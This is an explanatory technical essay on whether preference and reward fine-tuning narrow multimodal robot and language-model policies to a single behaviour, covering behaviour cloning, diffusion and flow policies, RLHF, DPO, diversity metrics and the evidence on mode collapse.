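# Does preference alignment erase legitimate alternative behaviours in multimodal policies?

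## Policies with several ways of acting, and how preference training changes them

In machine learning, a policy is a model that maps a situation to a probability distribution over actions or outputs. Many situations allow more than one good action. For example, a robot arm pushing a block towards a target, with an obstacle in between, can reach the target by going round the left side or the right. Each route is a mode, which is a distinct, internally consistent way of acting that is well separated from the others. A multimodal policy gives appreciable probability to two or more modes in the same situation.

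In robot learning, "multimodal" has its statistical meaning, which is that a distribution has several peaks. Most writing on AI uses the word for models that handle text and images together. The statistical sense describes a policy's actions rather than its types of input, so a policy whose only input is its own joint angles can be multimodal. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact definition, in which the demonstrated actions for a given observation fall into a finite number of sets, with a gap greater than zero between any two of them.

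After a policy's initial training, developers often adjust it using judgements about which of two outputs is better, a step called preference fine-tuning. The worry is that a policy that could pass an obstacle on either side will afterwards pass it on only one.

### Why a policy that predicts the average hits the obstacle

Many robot policies start from behaviour cloning, a form of imitation learning. A person demonstrates the task many times while a computer records the camera images and the person's actions, and a neural network learns to predict the action at each moment from the image. In the simplest version, regression, the network outputs a single action, and training reduces the squared distance between that action and the demonstrated one.

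Let −1 stand for steering left, +1 for steering right and 0 for going straight ahead into the obstacle. Half of the demonstrations go left and half go right. If the network predicts f, its average squared error is

½(f + 1)² + ½(f − 1)² = f² + 1

which is smallest at f = 0. A network that always steered right, and so always got past, would have an error of 2. The crash has an error of 1. More demonstrations in the same proportions would not help, and neither would a larger network, because 0 really is the best answer to the question that the training poses. Bishop (1994), in *Mixture Density Networks*, proved the general result. The squared error splits into two parts: the distance between the network's output and the average of the correct answers for that input, and the spread of the correct answers around their average. Training can reduce only the distance, so it drives the output to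 the average, and the average of several correct answers need not be correct.

In *Manipulate by Seeing*, Wang, Dasari and colleagues (2023) tested this case on a real robot arm. They collected 100 demonstrations of pushing a block past an obstacle, split equally between left and right, and ran 20 trials of each method. Regression-based behaviour cloning failed every trial, pushing the block forward into the obstacle. Their own method, which predicts the outcomes of many candidate actions and picks the one that ends nearest the goal, succeeded in 95%. A simulated experiment in *ABC* (2022) isolates the mixed demonstrations as the cause. An agent starts in one corner and has to reach one of two others. Behaviour cloning did well when trained on demonstrations of either target alone, but earned no meaningful reward when trained on both sets together.

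These failures show that a robot needs at least one mode, but they don't prove that it needs several. Averaging produces an action that belongs to no mode, whereas a policy that always goes left gets past the obstacle. When Datres and colleagues had a surgical robot grasp tissue in either of two ways, the regression policy failed in every trial, but another policy that had collapsed to a single way of grasping succeeded in 85% of trials.

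### How diffusion and flow policies turn noise into an action

The remedy is to have the network output a distribution and sample an action from it. Bishop's networks output the centres, widths and weights of several bell curves. In the obstacle example, one curve would be centred at −1 and another at +1, each with a weight of one half. More recent robot policies use the kind of generative models that produce images, and the survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) attributes this change to the variety in human demonstrations.

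Each training example for a flow policy combines a demonstrated action a with a random number z (the noise) to give a point on the straight line between them, x = t·a + (1 − t)·z, where t runs from 0 at the noise to 1 at the action. The network receives x, t and the observation, and learns to predict a − z, the direction from the noise to the action. To act, the policy draws fresh noise and follows the predicted directions in small steps until t reaches 1. Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) used nine steps in *Much Ado About Noising*.

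The training error is still a squared error, so the network still learns an average, but only over the demonstrations whose lines could have passed through the current point. In the obstacle example, with noise drawn from a standard normal distribution, about 88% of the lines through x = +0.5 at t = 0.5 end at +1. The predicted direction there is therefore to the right, and that share grows further along the path. With exact predictions and small enough steps, every positive draw of noise ends at +1 and every negative draw at −1, so each side gets half of the runs. A policy that covered the whole path in one step would land on 0 again.

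Diffusion policies work on the same principle. *Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023) trained a network to predict the noise added to demonstrated actions. To act, the policy starts from pure noise and repeatedly subtracts the predicted noise, adding a little fresh randomness at each step. Both the starting noise and the later randomness influence which mode the action ends in. The policy also generates a short sequence of actions at a time, because actions sampled separately for each moment could come from different modes and make the robot jitter between left and right. In a task with a T-shaped block, Chi and colleagues showed that their policy could go round the block on either side and kept to one side within each rollout (one complete run of a policy on a task). However, Pan and colleagues later found no separate modes in their own flow policy on the same task.

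### From comparisons to a changed policy

Behaviour cloning reproduces what the demonstrators did, including their clumsy runs. Preference fine-tuning adds a judgement about which behaviour is better. The policy before this fine-tuning is called the reference policy. Language models go through the same procedure, with the prompt as the situation and the reply as the action.

Preference training begins by asking people to compare pairs of behaviours. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people two clips of a simulated robot or a video game, each one to two seconds long, and asked which they preferred. A typical answer took three to five seconds, and a whole task needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. People could also call the clips equally good, which the training data recorded as an even split. In the obstacle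 example, this option lets a rater say that left and right are both fine. Many later datasets record only a winner and a loser for each pair, so indifference can appear only as disagreement across many records.

The next step turns the comparisons into a reward, a number r for each output. The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the chance of preferring output A to output B depends on their rewards as follows:

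P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

The probability that a rater prefers output A to output B depends only on the difference between their rewards. If the rewards are equal, each output has a 50% chance of being preferred; if A's reward is 1.39 higher, A is preferred 80% of the time. Chess ratings work the same way, with the gap between two players' ratings predicting how often one beats the other. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to assign rewards that make the recorded judgements as probable as possible. If raters split evenly between passing left and passing right, the two get equal rewards. If 80% of the answers favour left, its reward is 1.39 higher, whether four in five raters always chose left or every rater chose left four times in five.

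Reinforcement learning then changes the policy. The policy produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more probable. Left to itself, this can go badly wrong: Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, expected incoherent text from a language model trained on a reward for positive sentiment and nothing else. They therefore subtracted a KL penalty, named after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another. Training maximises

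average reward − β × KL(new policy ‖ reference policy)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. For a single output, the charge is β times the logarithm of its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the reference policy. An output that has become twice as probable costs 0.69β. A policy that used to pass left and right equally often, and now always passes left, pays exactly that: abandoning a mode has a price, and the price is finite. With this set-up and 5,000 human comparisons, Ziegler and colleagues produced a model whose continuations people preferred to the original model's 86% of the time.

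The full sequence of comparisons, reward model and reinforcement learning is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Researchers disagree about how its penalty affects variety. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, uses the penalty to limit over-optimisation of the reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, add that it preserves diversity and prevents mode collapse, in which nearly all probability is concentrated on one or a few modes. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, argue that the penalty causes the loss of diversity, based on the form of the optimal policy.

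Rafailov and colleagues also found a way to do without the separate reward model. In the exact solution to the penalised objective, an output's reward equals β times the logarithm of its probability ratio, new policy to reference policy, plus a term that is the same for every output in that situation. The Bradley-Terry model uses only differences, so the common term cancels, and the policy's own probabilities can stand in for the reward. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on the pairs themselves, by minimising

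−log σ( β log[π(w)/π_ref(w)] − β log[π(l)/π_ref(l)] )

Here w is the winning output, l the losing one, π the new policy, π_ref the reference policy, and σ the function 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. Each update raises the probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser, and the changes are largest for pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly. The formula does not include the rater's reason for the preference. If the losing rollout was jerky and also passed on the right, the update lowers the probability of the whole rollout, including the right-hand route.

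Robot researchers have adapted the method to diffusion policies. In *Preference Aligned Visuomotor Diffusion Policies for Deformable Object Manipulation* (2026), a reference policy first learns from a large set of demonstrations, and a second round of training then contrasts winning demonstrations with losing ones. Preferences do not always come from people. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes the 260,000 preference pairs for Olmo 3, a family of open language models. In 125,000 of them, a large model's reply simply counts as the winner over a much smaller model's, and a GPT model judged another 125,000.

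### Reward fine-tuning

Reward fine-tuning also uses reinforcement learning, but it trains a policy on a score for task success or progress, without comparisons. For language models, the score can come from a fixed rule, such as a check that the answer to a sum is right. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes this as replacing RLHF's learned reward model with a deterministic verifier. For robots, the survey *Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models* (2026) describes both reward fine-tuning and preference training. DPPO improves a cloned diffusion policy with rewards from new rollouts, while FDPP first learns a reward from preferences and then applies reinforcement learning.

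This difference affects how to interpret a lost mode. If a policy is scored only on reaching the target, the left and right routes score the same, so the loss of either one comes from the training process and not from the score. Preference data can contain a real preference for the left route, so the loss of the right one may reflect that preference. These two causes are hard to tell apart in a finished language model because developers often use both kinds of training. Olmo 3, for example, went through supervised training on example replies, then direct preference optimisation, then reinforcement learning on verifiable answers.

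### The argument in five premises

Longhini, Emukpere and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Mode Discovery for Fine-tuning Multimodal Generative Policies*, make the case against narrowing for robots. Fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, they write, often collapses diverse behaviours into a single one that maximises reward, and a robot needs the diversity to cope with disturbances and unforeseen situations. Their subject is reward fine-tuning. Slocum and colleagues make a related case about preference-trained language models, where the loss falls on minority viewpoints. Put together and applied to preference fine-tuning in general, the argument runs:

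1. Before fine-tuning, the policy gave appreciable probability to several modes in the same situation.
2. Preference fine-tuning concentrates nearly all of that probability on one mode.
3. The modes that lost out were legitimate alternatives: they did the task, stayed within permitted limits, and someone had reason to prefer them.
4. Users and developers cannot readily recover the lost modes with an instruction, an example or a control input.
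5. The loss does harm, by making the policy less robust, by taking choices away from users, or by leaving some people's values unrepresented.

The argument needs all five. If a policy never had two modes, preference training can't remove one of them, and if a user can still call up a mode on request, it has hardly been lost. There are also reasons to welcome some narrowing. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A language model should know about it but should not assert it in half of its answers. Pan and colleagues point out that robot control differs from image generation because any action that leads to good performance is good enough. The arm in Wang and colleagues' experiment needed only one way round the obstacle, and a second would not have raised its score.

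## What makes an alternative legitimate, and what counts as erasing it

A robot that stops dropping cups has lost a behaviour, and nobody should want it back. The complaint about preference fine-tuning is that it also removes behaviours worth keeping, so the complaint depends on some way of telling the two apart. A mode is a legitimate alternative when three things are true of it:

- It does the task.
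- It stays within permitted limits, such as the law, safety rules and the operator's instructions.
- Someone has reason to prefer it, at least some of the time.

### Five cases

Suppose a policy can push a block round either the left or the right of an obstacle. On a bare, symmetrical table both routes do the task and break no rules, so a user who cares only where the block ends up has no reason to prefer the right. Such a reason has to come from a change in conditions, such as a cable that later lies across the left-hand side. Datres and colleagues give the example of inverse kinematics, the calculation of which joint angles put a robot's hand in a given place. Several quite different arm postures often work, and a policy that keeps only one of them has no substitute when an obstacle or a joint limit rules it out. The spare mode is useful as a backup when conditions change, so it may have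 no value on a production line where the layout never changes.

A robot can hand a cup to a patient quickly or gently. This is the clearest of the five cases because real people would choose differently. A patient with a weak grip wants the gentle handover, and a patient in a hurry wants the fast one. The conditions can still conflict, because a speed that suits one patient may hurt another, so someone with clinical knowledge has to set the limit. If the robot's cameras cannot tell the two patients apart, a limit that protects the frail one also prevents the other from getting the fast handover.

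A demonstrator's shaky grasp looks easy to dismiss, since nobody prefers it. It may not even be a separate mode. Modes have gaps between them, whereas a tremor usually produces a blurred version of the steady grasp, so smoothing it out removes variation within one mode. It is harder to judge a sound way of grasping that the policy performs badly. In a simulated lifting task with two modes, the policy that Longhini and colleagues started from succeeded in only 14% of attempts, and neither mode was reliable. After fine-tuning with an extra reward for keeping modes distinct, one version of the policy averaged 99% success across the two. A developer who had judged the modes by their initial success would have discarded both. It is fairer to judge a mode by how well the robot could carry it out after practice, which tests of the current policy can't measure.

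Suppose a delivery robot can cut through a crowded waiting room or take a longer route that keeps away from bystanders. The bystanders have reason to prefer the longer route, but they neither own the robot nor rate its rollouts. If only the reasons of users and raters count, the longer route is just a slow way of doing the job. If the reasons of anyone affected count, it is clearly legitimate. A reward for speed would favour the short route, while a rule that the robot must stay two metres from people would leave only the longer one. Either would settle whose reasons count without anyone having discussed it.

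The last case is a moral question with two defensible answers, such as whether to break a promise to a dead parent in order to help a living sibling. No program can check either answer. Here an answer "does the task" if it is well reasoned, but people who disagree about the question often disagree about that too, which raises the separate problem of whose values should count. Unlike the robot, a language model can set out both answers in one reply. Counting different-looking replies is therefore a poor way to tell whether both answers survive. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) point out in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* that a model's outputs can vary a great deal statistically without covering different perspectives, and can look alike while keeping the stances that matter.

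Most of these cases need a human judge, and when a program can judge, it usually covers only part of the question. d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, built ModeBench, a set of problems that each have several correct solutions, with a program that checks every answer and identifies which solution it is. In one group of problems, the model chooses ingredients that satisfy stock, nutritional and dietary limits, but the program does not test taste, ease of preparation or food safety. d'Aliberti and colleagues warn that a solution may pass the check and still be risky or costly, and that the number of modes does not measure their worth.

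### The case for a narrower policy

There is a good argument that preference alignment should narrow a policy's behaviour. Developers fine-tune a policy on preferences because some of its behaviour is worse than the rest, and successful training should remove the worse behaviour. On this view, a narrower distribution is not evidence that anything of value has been lost.

The best evidence for this view comes from Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*. They start from the observation that random text is as varied as text can be, and useless. They gave language models 108 open-ended programming tasks and counted a program as valid only if it ran without error, and returned something, on every test input. Two programs counted as the same if they returned the same results. The score is

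effective semantic diversity = number of different valid outputs / number of outputs generated

On diversity measures that ignore quality, preference-tuned models often looked less varied than models without preference tuning. When Shypula and colleagues took quality into account, the preference-tuned models scored as more varied in both programming and creative writing.

That is a real point in favour of preference tuning, but there is a second half to the result. When Shypula and colleagues looked only at the high-quality programs, the preference-tuned models were less varied. They came out ahead overall because they wrote so many more programs that worked. Some invented numbers show how this can happen. If 20 programs out of 100 run and 18 of those are different, the score is 0.18. If 80 run after tuning and 40 are different, the score rises to 0.40, although half of the working programs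 are now repeats. (A larger set usually contains more repeats anyway, so Shypula and colleagues used comparisons between pairs of programs for this check.)

The argument does not distinguish variety due to errors from variety among good outputs. Losing errors is an improvement, but losing good alternatives may not be. The share of lost diversity that comes from removing errors differs widely between tasks. In the Olmo 3 language models, Karouzos and colleagues attribute more than 90% of the lost diversity on one programming test to the removal of errors, but only about 17% on a test of following instructions.

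Removing errors does not require reducing variety among the good outputs. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, prove that an ideal training step, which raises reward while keeping the policy close to its previous version, multiplies the probabilities of equally rewarded outputs by the same factor. Suppose a policy passes an obstacle on the left in 40% of runs, passes it on the right in 40% and crashes in 20%. A series of ideal steps that eliminated the crashes would leave it going left half of the time and right half of the time. If it ends up always going left, something besides the removal of crashes has changed the policy. Huang and colleagues suggest sampling error as one possible cause. Real training estimates each step from a limited sample. For a simplified procedure in which a model repeatedly trains on its own outputs,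 they show that the random estimation errors can reduce variety on average even though they favour no particular output.

A defender of narrowing can still reasonably argue that two correct outputs can differ in worth, and that losing one does no harm if nobody had reason to prefer it. Anyone who alleges harm therefore has to show that correct outputs have become less varied and also identify the person or situation that the missing mode would have served.

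### Erased, suppressed or merely not the default

If the missing mode was legitimate, it matters how completely it has been lost. If a policy passes on the left in 80% of runs and on the right in 20%, the right-hand route is not the default, but it will still appear over repeated runs. A suppressed mode rarely appears on its own, but an instruction, an example or a changed setting can still bring it out. A mode is erased if no practical means brings it out. Teaching it again with new demonstrations doesn't count as bringing it out, because that would also work for a behaviour the policy never had.

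One method of fine-tuning robots suppresses behaviours without erasing them. It leaves a diffusion policy unchanged and trains a small second network, the steering policy, to choose its starting noise. A robot with such a network might take the left-hand route every time. But as Longhini and colleagues note, a developer can remove the steering policy and return to ordinary sampling, so the diffusion policy can still produce the right-hand route.

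Watching rollouts alone is a weak test of whether a mode has been erased. If a mode has probability p, the chance that it is absent from n independent rollouts is (1 − p)ⁿ. A test of 50 rollouts therefore has about an 8% chance (0.95⁵⁰) of missing a mode with a probability of 5%. It takes 59 rollouts to bring that risk below 5%, and 299 if the mode's probability is 1%. Longhini and colleagues ran 1,024 episodes per evaluation, so a mode that never appears in one of their evaluations very likely has a probability below about 0.3%. Datres and colleagues count a mode as represented if its probability exceeds a chosen threshold, which avoids any claim that a mode's probability is zero.

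Even a very large sample can mislead, because it tests only one way of asking. d'Aliberti and colleagues collected 512 answers to each of 32 problems, in every group and at three levels of difficulty, from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Among the problems were algebra exercises in which each mode is a different series of steps and at least five are known to work. At the second level of difficulty, the model produced an average of 1.00 different correct solutions in 512 attempts. It would be natural to conclude that the other four had gone. But the prompt contained guidance on solving the problem, and in a separate test, wording without that guidance added an average of 0.87 different solutions to every eight correct answers. Solutions that hardly ever appeared under one wording were easy to find under another. (There is no earlier version of GPT-5.6 Sol in this test, so it can't show whether training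 caused the concentration.)

A much smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, comes closer to erasure. After reward fine-tuning, it gave the same solution to each algebra problem every time, with or without the guidance. d'Aliberti and colleagues also varied the temperature, the setting that controls how readily a model samples its less probable outputs. On graph-colouring problems, the chance that two correct answers differed never rose above 2.1%, compared with 56% for a model that had regularly rehearsed every solution it found in training. They rightly describe their results as concentration rather than "literal extinction". A language model gives every possible output some probability above zero, so the strength of a claim of erasure depends on how many ways of recovering the missing outputs people have tried.

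Suppression during training can also become more permanent. In these experiments, the model generated 16 answers to a problem before each update. A solution with a probability of 1% appears in about 15% of such batches, and one with a probability of 0.1% appears in fewer than 2%. A solution that does not appear earns no reward, so its chance of recovering falls as it becomes rarer.

### Measuring the modes that remain

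Suppose that a robot pushes the block 100 times before fine-tuning and 100 times after it, with these results:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Left: successes / rollouts | 45 / 50 | 90 / 90 |
| Right: successes / rollouts | 40 / 50 | 4 / 10 |
| Total success | 85% | 94% |
| Success averaged per mode | 85% | 70% |
| Modes solved at 80% or better | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Entropy over modes | 1.00 | 0.47 |
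| Vendi score | 2.00 | 1.38 |
| Diversity among correct outputs | 0.50 | 0.08 |

Total success rises by nine percentage points even though the policy's success rate on the right has halved. The policy now succeeds every time it goes left, and it goes left in most rollouts. A developer who looked only at total success would miss the loss on the right. Each of the other measures also captures only part of the change.

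**Success averaged per mode** gives every mode equal weight, however often the policy uses it. With K modes and a success rate of sᵢ in mode i, it is

(s₁ + s₂ + … + s_K) / K

In the example, it falls from (0.90 + 0.80)/2 to (1.00 + 0.40)/2. Real policies show far larger gaps. In a task with 24 routes past obstacles, one of the fine-tuning methods that Longhini and colleagues tested raised total success from 94% to 100%, while the per-mode average fell from 86% to 4%. That 4% is one twenty-fourth, because the policy used a single route and the other 23 scored zero. The measure therefore gives zero both to a route the robot can no longer follow and to one it never tries. To tell them apart, an experimenter would have to make the robot attempt the route.

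**The share of modes solved** is the fraction of the K modes whose success rate reaches a threshold, which Longhini and colleagues set at 80%. This is easy to read, but a mode's decline from 100% to 81% doesn't change it, while a drop from 80% to 79% counts as a complete loss.

**Entropy over modes** describes how evenly the policy spreads its rollouts. If pᵢ is the fraction of rollouts in mode i, it is

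H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + p_K log p_K)

With logarithms to base K, entropy runs from 0, when the policy uses only one mode, to 1, when it uses all of them equally. It doesn't measure success, so the lifting policy that failed in 86% of its attempts could still have an entropy of 0.97. A low value isn't necessarily bad, since a hospital robot might have good reason to use the gentle handover for nine patients in ten.

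These three measures all need somebody to list the modes in advance and assign each rollout to one. The **Vendi score**, which Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, adapted from measures of biodiversity, needs only a rule for how similar any two outputs are, from 0 for completely different to 1 for identical. The user puts the similarities of n outputs into an n × n table, divides every entry by n and calculates the table's eigenvalues, λ₁ to λₙ, which add up to 1. The score is

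exp(−(λ₁ log λ₁ + … + λₙ log λₙ))

with natural logarithms. It gives the effective number of different outputs: 1 if all are identical and n if no two have anything in common. *VendiRL* (2025) applies it to skills that an agent learns by reinforcement learning. If two rollouts in the example have a similarity of 1 on the same side and 0 on opposite sides, the nonzero eigenvalues are simply the shares of left and right, and the score falls from 2.00 to 1.38. But the choice of rule matters a great deal. If opposite sides have a similarity of 0.5, even a perfectly equal split scores only 1.75. If the rule looks only at where the block ends up, all successful rollouts are identical. The score also does not depend on whether an output is any good, and Friedman and Dieng advise using it alongside a measure of quality.

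A single diversity score also doesn't show which kind of diversity has changed. A collection can be diverse because it has many categories, because it is spread evenly across them or because the categories are far apart. In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested 21 measures on data in which they varied one of these properties at a time. None of the measures responded to just one property. A fall in the Vendi score, which was among the better measures, could therefore mean that a mode has disappeared, that the policy uses it less or that it has come to resemble the others. For text, similarity is usually calculated from lists of numbers that a model produces to represent sentences, and some measures did well with one such model and badly with another.

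**Diversity among correct outputs** removes failures before measuring anything. d'Aliberti and colleagues define it as

1 − (q₁² + q₂² + … + q_K²)

where qᵢ is the fraction of correct outputs that belong to mode i. This is the chance that two correct outputs, picked at random, belong to different modes. In the example it drops from 0.50 to 0.08. A simpler alternative is to count the different correct solutions in a fixed number of attempts, but that count tends to rise as a policy becomes more accurate, and the rise can hide a loss of variety. The formula avoids this problem, at the price of leaving out accuracy entirely. It also has no value for a policy with no correct outputs, and it needs at least two of them to give an estimate.

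Using this measure, d'Aliberti and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-3B before and after reward fine-tuning, across three training methods and five groups of problems. Diversity among correct solutions fell in 14 of the 15 comparisons. The training rewarded correctness alone and did not use human preferences.

The figures also depend on what counts as a different solution. In one group of problems, the model writes a short program that finds a divisor for each of several numbers, and each list of divisors is a separate mode. A training method from d'Aliberti and colleagues preserved about 0.4 more of these modes per eight attempts than ordinary reward fine-tuning did. When they recounted with paired divisors treated as the same, such as 2 and 9 for 18, the advantage shrank to less than 0.1 at one level of difficulty and vanished at another.

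## Whether imitation learning gives a policy several modes to begin with

The first premise of the argument is that the policy had several modes before fine-tuning. Robotics researchers have designed policies to learn several modes, and their early reports were encouraging. In more recent tests, many of these policies acted in only one way in a given situation, even when the demonstrations included two.

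### Policies designed to copy varied demonstrations

Florence, Lynch and colleagues (2021), in *Implicit Behavioral Cloning*, trained a network that assigns a score, called the energy, to each pair of an observation and a possible action. Training lowers the energy of demonstrated actions relative to counter-examples, and the robot then searches for a low-energy action. In the obstacle example, the energy could be low at −1 and +1 and high at 0, so the search would end on one side or the other.

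Shafiullah, Cui and colleagues (2022), in *Behavior Transformers*, sorted the demonstrated actions into clusters. Their policy samples a cluster using learned probabilities, then adds a small correction to the cluster's centre. In a driving simulator, half of the demonstrations went left round a building and half went right. Their policy went left in 34% of rollouts and right in 64%, whereas a regression policy went right in 98% and never left. In a task with two blocks, the Behavior Transformers policy reached the red one first in 54% of rollouts, close to the 50% in the demonstrations.

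Chi and colleagues reported that their diffusion policy approached the T-shaped block equally often from the left and from the right, while the energy-based policy favoured one side. This case study used one block position and the best-performing version of each policy.

Varied rollouts do not prove that a policy has several modes, because the variety may come from the starting positions. A policy might always go left when the block starts slightly to the left, and right otherwise. To control for this, Jia, Blessing and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Diverse Behaviors*, ran each policy many times from the same starting states, calculated the entropy over modes for each state, and averaged the results. In a simulated task with 24 routes past six obstacles, three diffusion policies had entropies between 0.86 and 0.90 and succeeded in at least 90% of runs. When the robot could push a box from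 the inside or the outside, the same three scored between 0.66 and 0.75. (A policy that used one way in 79% of runs and the other in 21% would score 0.74.) *Diffusion-2BC* (2026) adds a smaller piece of evidence from driving, reporting that a basic diffusion policy could make conflicting left and right decisions, though it navigated city streets inconsistently.

So a cloned policy can have several modes, but the result was fragile even in these tests. When Jia and colleagues gave the policies camera images of the box task instead of exact positions, the three entropies fell to between 0.09 and 0.15, and success fell to about a third.

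### Ten policies that each picked a direction

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Immiscible Diffusion Policy*, tested a diffusion policy under conditions that should have made it easy to keep two modes. In Push-T, the task with the T-shaped block, they started the block 180° from its target orientation, so the robot could turn it clockwise or anticlockwise equally well. Of their 206 demonstrations, 43% turned the block one way and 57% the other. To remove this imbalance, they made half of every training batch a mirror image of the other half. They trained ten policies this way, each with a different random seed, and ran each 50 times from the same starting position.

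On average, a policy turned the block in its more common direction in 97.6% of rollouts. Eight of the ten policies each turned it in only one direction across all 50 rollouts, and the other two used their second direction in about 12% of rollouts on average. The more common direction varied between seeds, which rules out the explanation that one direction was easier. The policies performed the task well, covering about 95% of the target area, so their scores did not reveal the lack of variety.

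This result is hard to reconcile with the one Chi and colleagues reported on Push-T, where the robot approached the block from each side equally often. The two tests measured different things, however, and Chi and colleagues showed the equal split for only one selected policy. A test of ten seeds is much better evidence of what usually happens.

### Why the starting noise stopped mattering

A diffusion policy relies on its starting noise to choose between modes. Zhang and colleagues first tested whether the method itself or only the trained network was at fault. They calculated the ideal noise prediction from the expert action sequences for the starting observation, without a neural network, and sampled from it in the usual number of steps. This produced both directions about equally often. From 256 noise samples, it reached 174 different expert sequences. With the same noise, the trained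 policies reached an average of 2.6, and three of them reached only one.

Zhang and colleagues trace the problem to how ordinary training pairs each demonstrated action with randomly drawn noise. Robot actions have few dimensions compared with images, and the modes can lie close together, so noisy versions of actions from different modes overlap. A noisy input in the overlap could have come from either mode, so the best prediction there is close to the average of the two. This is harmless if the predictions separate again as the noise decreases, but the network has to learn that separation from limited data and may learn it too weakly.

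In the obstacle example, halfway along the path from noise to action (t = 0.5), the ideal estimate of the final action is −0.76 for a point at x = −0.5 and +0.76 for a point at x = +0.5, so the two points move apart. If a network had learned only 5.6% of this response, its estimates would be −0.04 and +0.04. If training had also happened to shift all its estimates to the right by 0.1, they would be +0.06 and +0.14, and both points would move toward actions to the right of zero.

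The figure of 5.6% comes from a measurement on Push-T. Zhang and colleagues moved the noisy input along the line between the centres of the two modes and recorded how far the predicted action changed. At the noise level where the modes begin to separate, the predicted action varied over a range of 4.29 in the exact calculation and 0.24 in the trained policies, which is 5.6% as much. When the response is this weak, small asymmetries can determine the direction. The robot's movements can then reinforce the choice, because each push changes the position from which it plans the next one.

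### Matching noise to actions

If random pairing is the cause, more orderly pairing should help. Zhang and colleagues kept the same noise but used Hungarian matching to pair actions with draws so that the total distance between them was as small as possible. For example, if a batch contains the actions −1 and +1 and the draws 0.3 and −0.8, the action −1 gets the draw −0.8 and the action +1 gets 0.3. Noise on the left is then usually paired with an action on the left, so the network has less overlap to sort out. The method needs no mode labels and changes neither the network nor how the robot samples actions afterwards.

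They tested it on five simulated tasks and on two tasks with a real humanoid robot that could use either arm. The second and third columns below give the share of rollouts in the mode that the ordinarily trained policy used least.

| Task (number of modes) | Ordinary pairing | Matched noise | Task score, ordinary → matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T (2) | 2.4% | 35.0% | 95.2% → 95.4% |
| Stack blocks (2) | 3.3% | 20.0% | 96.7% → 96.7% |
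| Place bread (2) | 4.4% | 33.3% | 100% → 97.8% |
| Place shoe (4) | 0% | 16.0% | 100% → 93.3% |
| Rotate QR code (4) | 0% | 11.1% | 86.7% → 73.3% |
| Humanoid, fruit to plate (2) | 0% | 50% | 75% → 60% |
| Humanoid, can to bin (2) | 0% | 50% | 100% → 90% |

On Push-T, the response range rose from 0.24 to 1.93, about 45% of the exact value. This is good evidence for the explanation, because only the pairing changed and the missing modes came back. On most tasks, though, the change only partly fixed the problem, and it sometimes lowered the success rate. In the QR-code task, the recovered mode worked in 40% of its attempts, compared with at least 85% for the two modes that ordinary training had used most. The humanoid figures come from one trained policy per method and at most 20 runs each, so chance may account for some of the decline there.

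### Two limits on how many modes a policy can have

Datres and colleagues prove a limit for each of two families of policies when an observation has K modes that are all at least Δ apart.

The first family includes ACT, a popular robot policy that uses a hidden code to choose actions. During training, an encoder network turns the demonstrated action into a code, and a decoder learns to reproduce the action from the code and the observation. A deployed robot has no demonstrated action to encode, so it draws a code at random. Training therefore penalises codes that differ from such random draws, with strength λ.

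This penalty limits how much information the code carries about the mode. To identify one of K equally likely modes without error, a code must carry log K units of information about the action, which is 0.69 for two modes and 2.77 for 16. Each unit adds at least λ to the loss. A policy that ignores the code avoids the penalty and has some fixed total loss C. A perfectly trained policy has a loss of at most C, so its code can carry at most C/λ units. If λ is greater than C/log K, the policy cannot reproduce every mode reliably. A smaller λ makes several modes possible but does not guarantee them, and several of the policies that Datres and colleagues trained with λ below this limit still failed to recover the modes.

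ACT's default strength is 10, which Datres and colleagues think is likely to produce a policy with one mode. The earlier benchmark by Jia and colleagues supports this. In its box-pushing task, ACT had an entropy of only 0.025 but the highest success rate of all the methods, at 89%, so losing a mode did not hurt its score.

Diffusion and flow policies belong to the second family, which is limited by smoothness. Let L be the largest factor by which a change in the starting noise can change the action (the Lipschitz constant). If two modes are separated by a gap of Δ, the noise values that produce them are separated by a strip at least Δ/L wide, and every draw within that strip produces an action that belongs to neither mode. In the obstacle example, the gap is 2. With L = 1, the strip is at least 2 wide, and if it is centred on zero it contains at least 68% of draws, so most runs would steer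 somewhere between left and right. With L = 20, the strip can be as narrow as 0.1 and contain only 4% of draws. A policy with a small L can also avoid the crashes if the strip is far from zero, where draws are rare, but then it hardly ever takes one of the routes.

In general, if N is the number of modes with a probability above τ, Datres and colleagues prove that

N ≤ 1 + c · L/Δ, with c = 2(√(2π)·|Φ⁻¹(τ)| + 1) / (√(2π)·τ)

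where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The result covers policies whose only randomness is the starting noise. It is a loose limit: for τ = 1%, c is about 545, so the formula rules out a second mode only if L is less than 1/545 of the gap. Its practical message is about direction. Techniques that stabilise training by making a network smoother also push it towards fewer modes.

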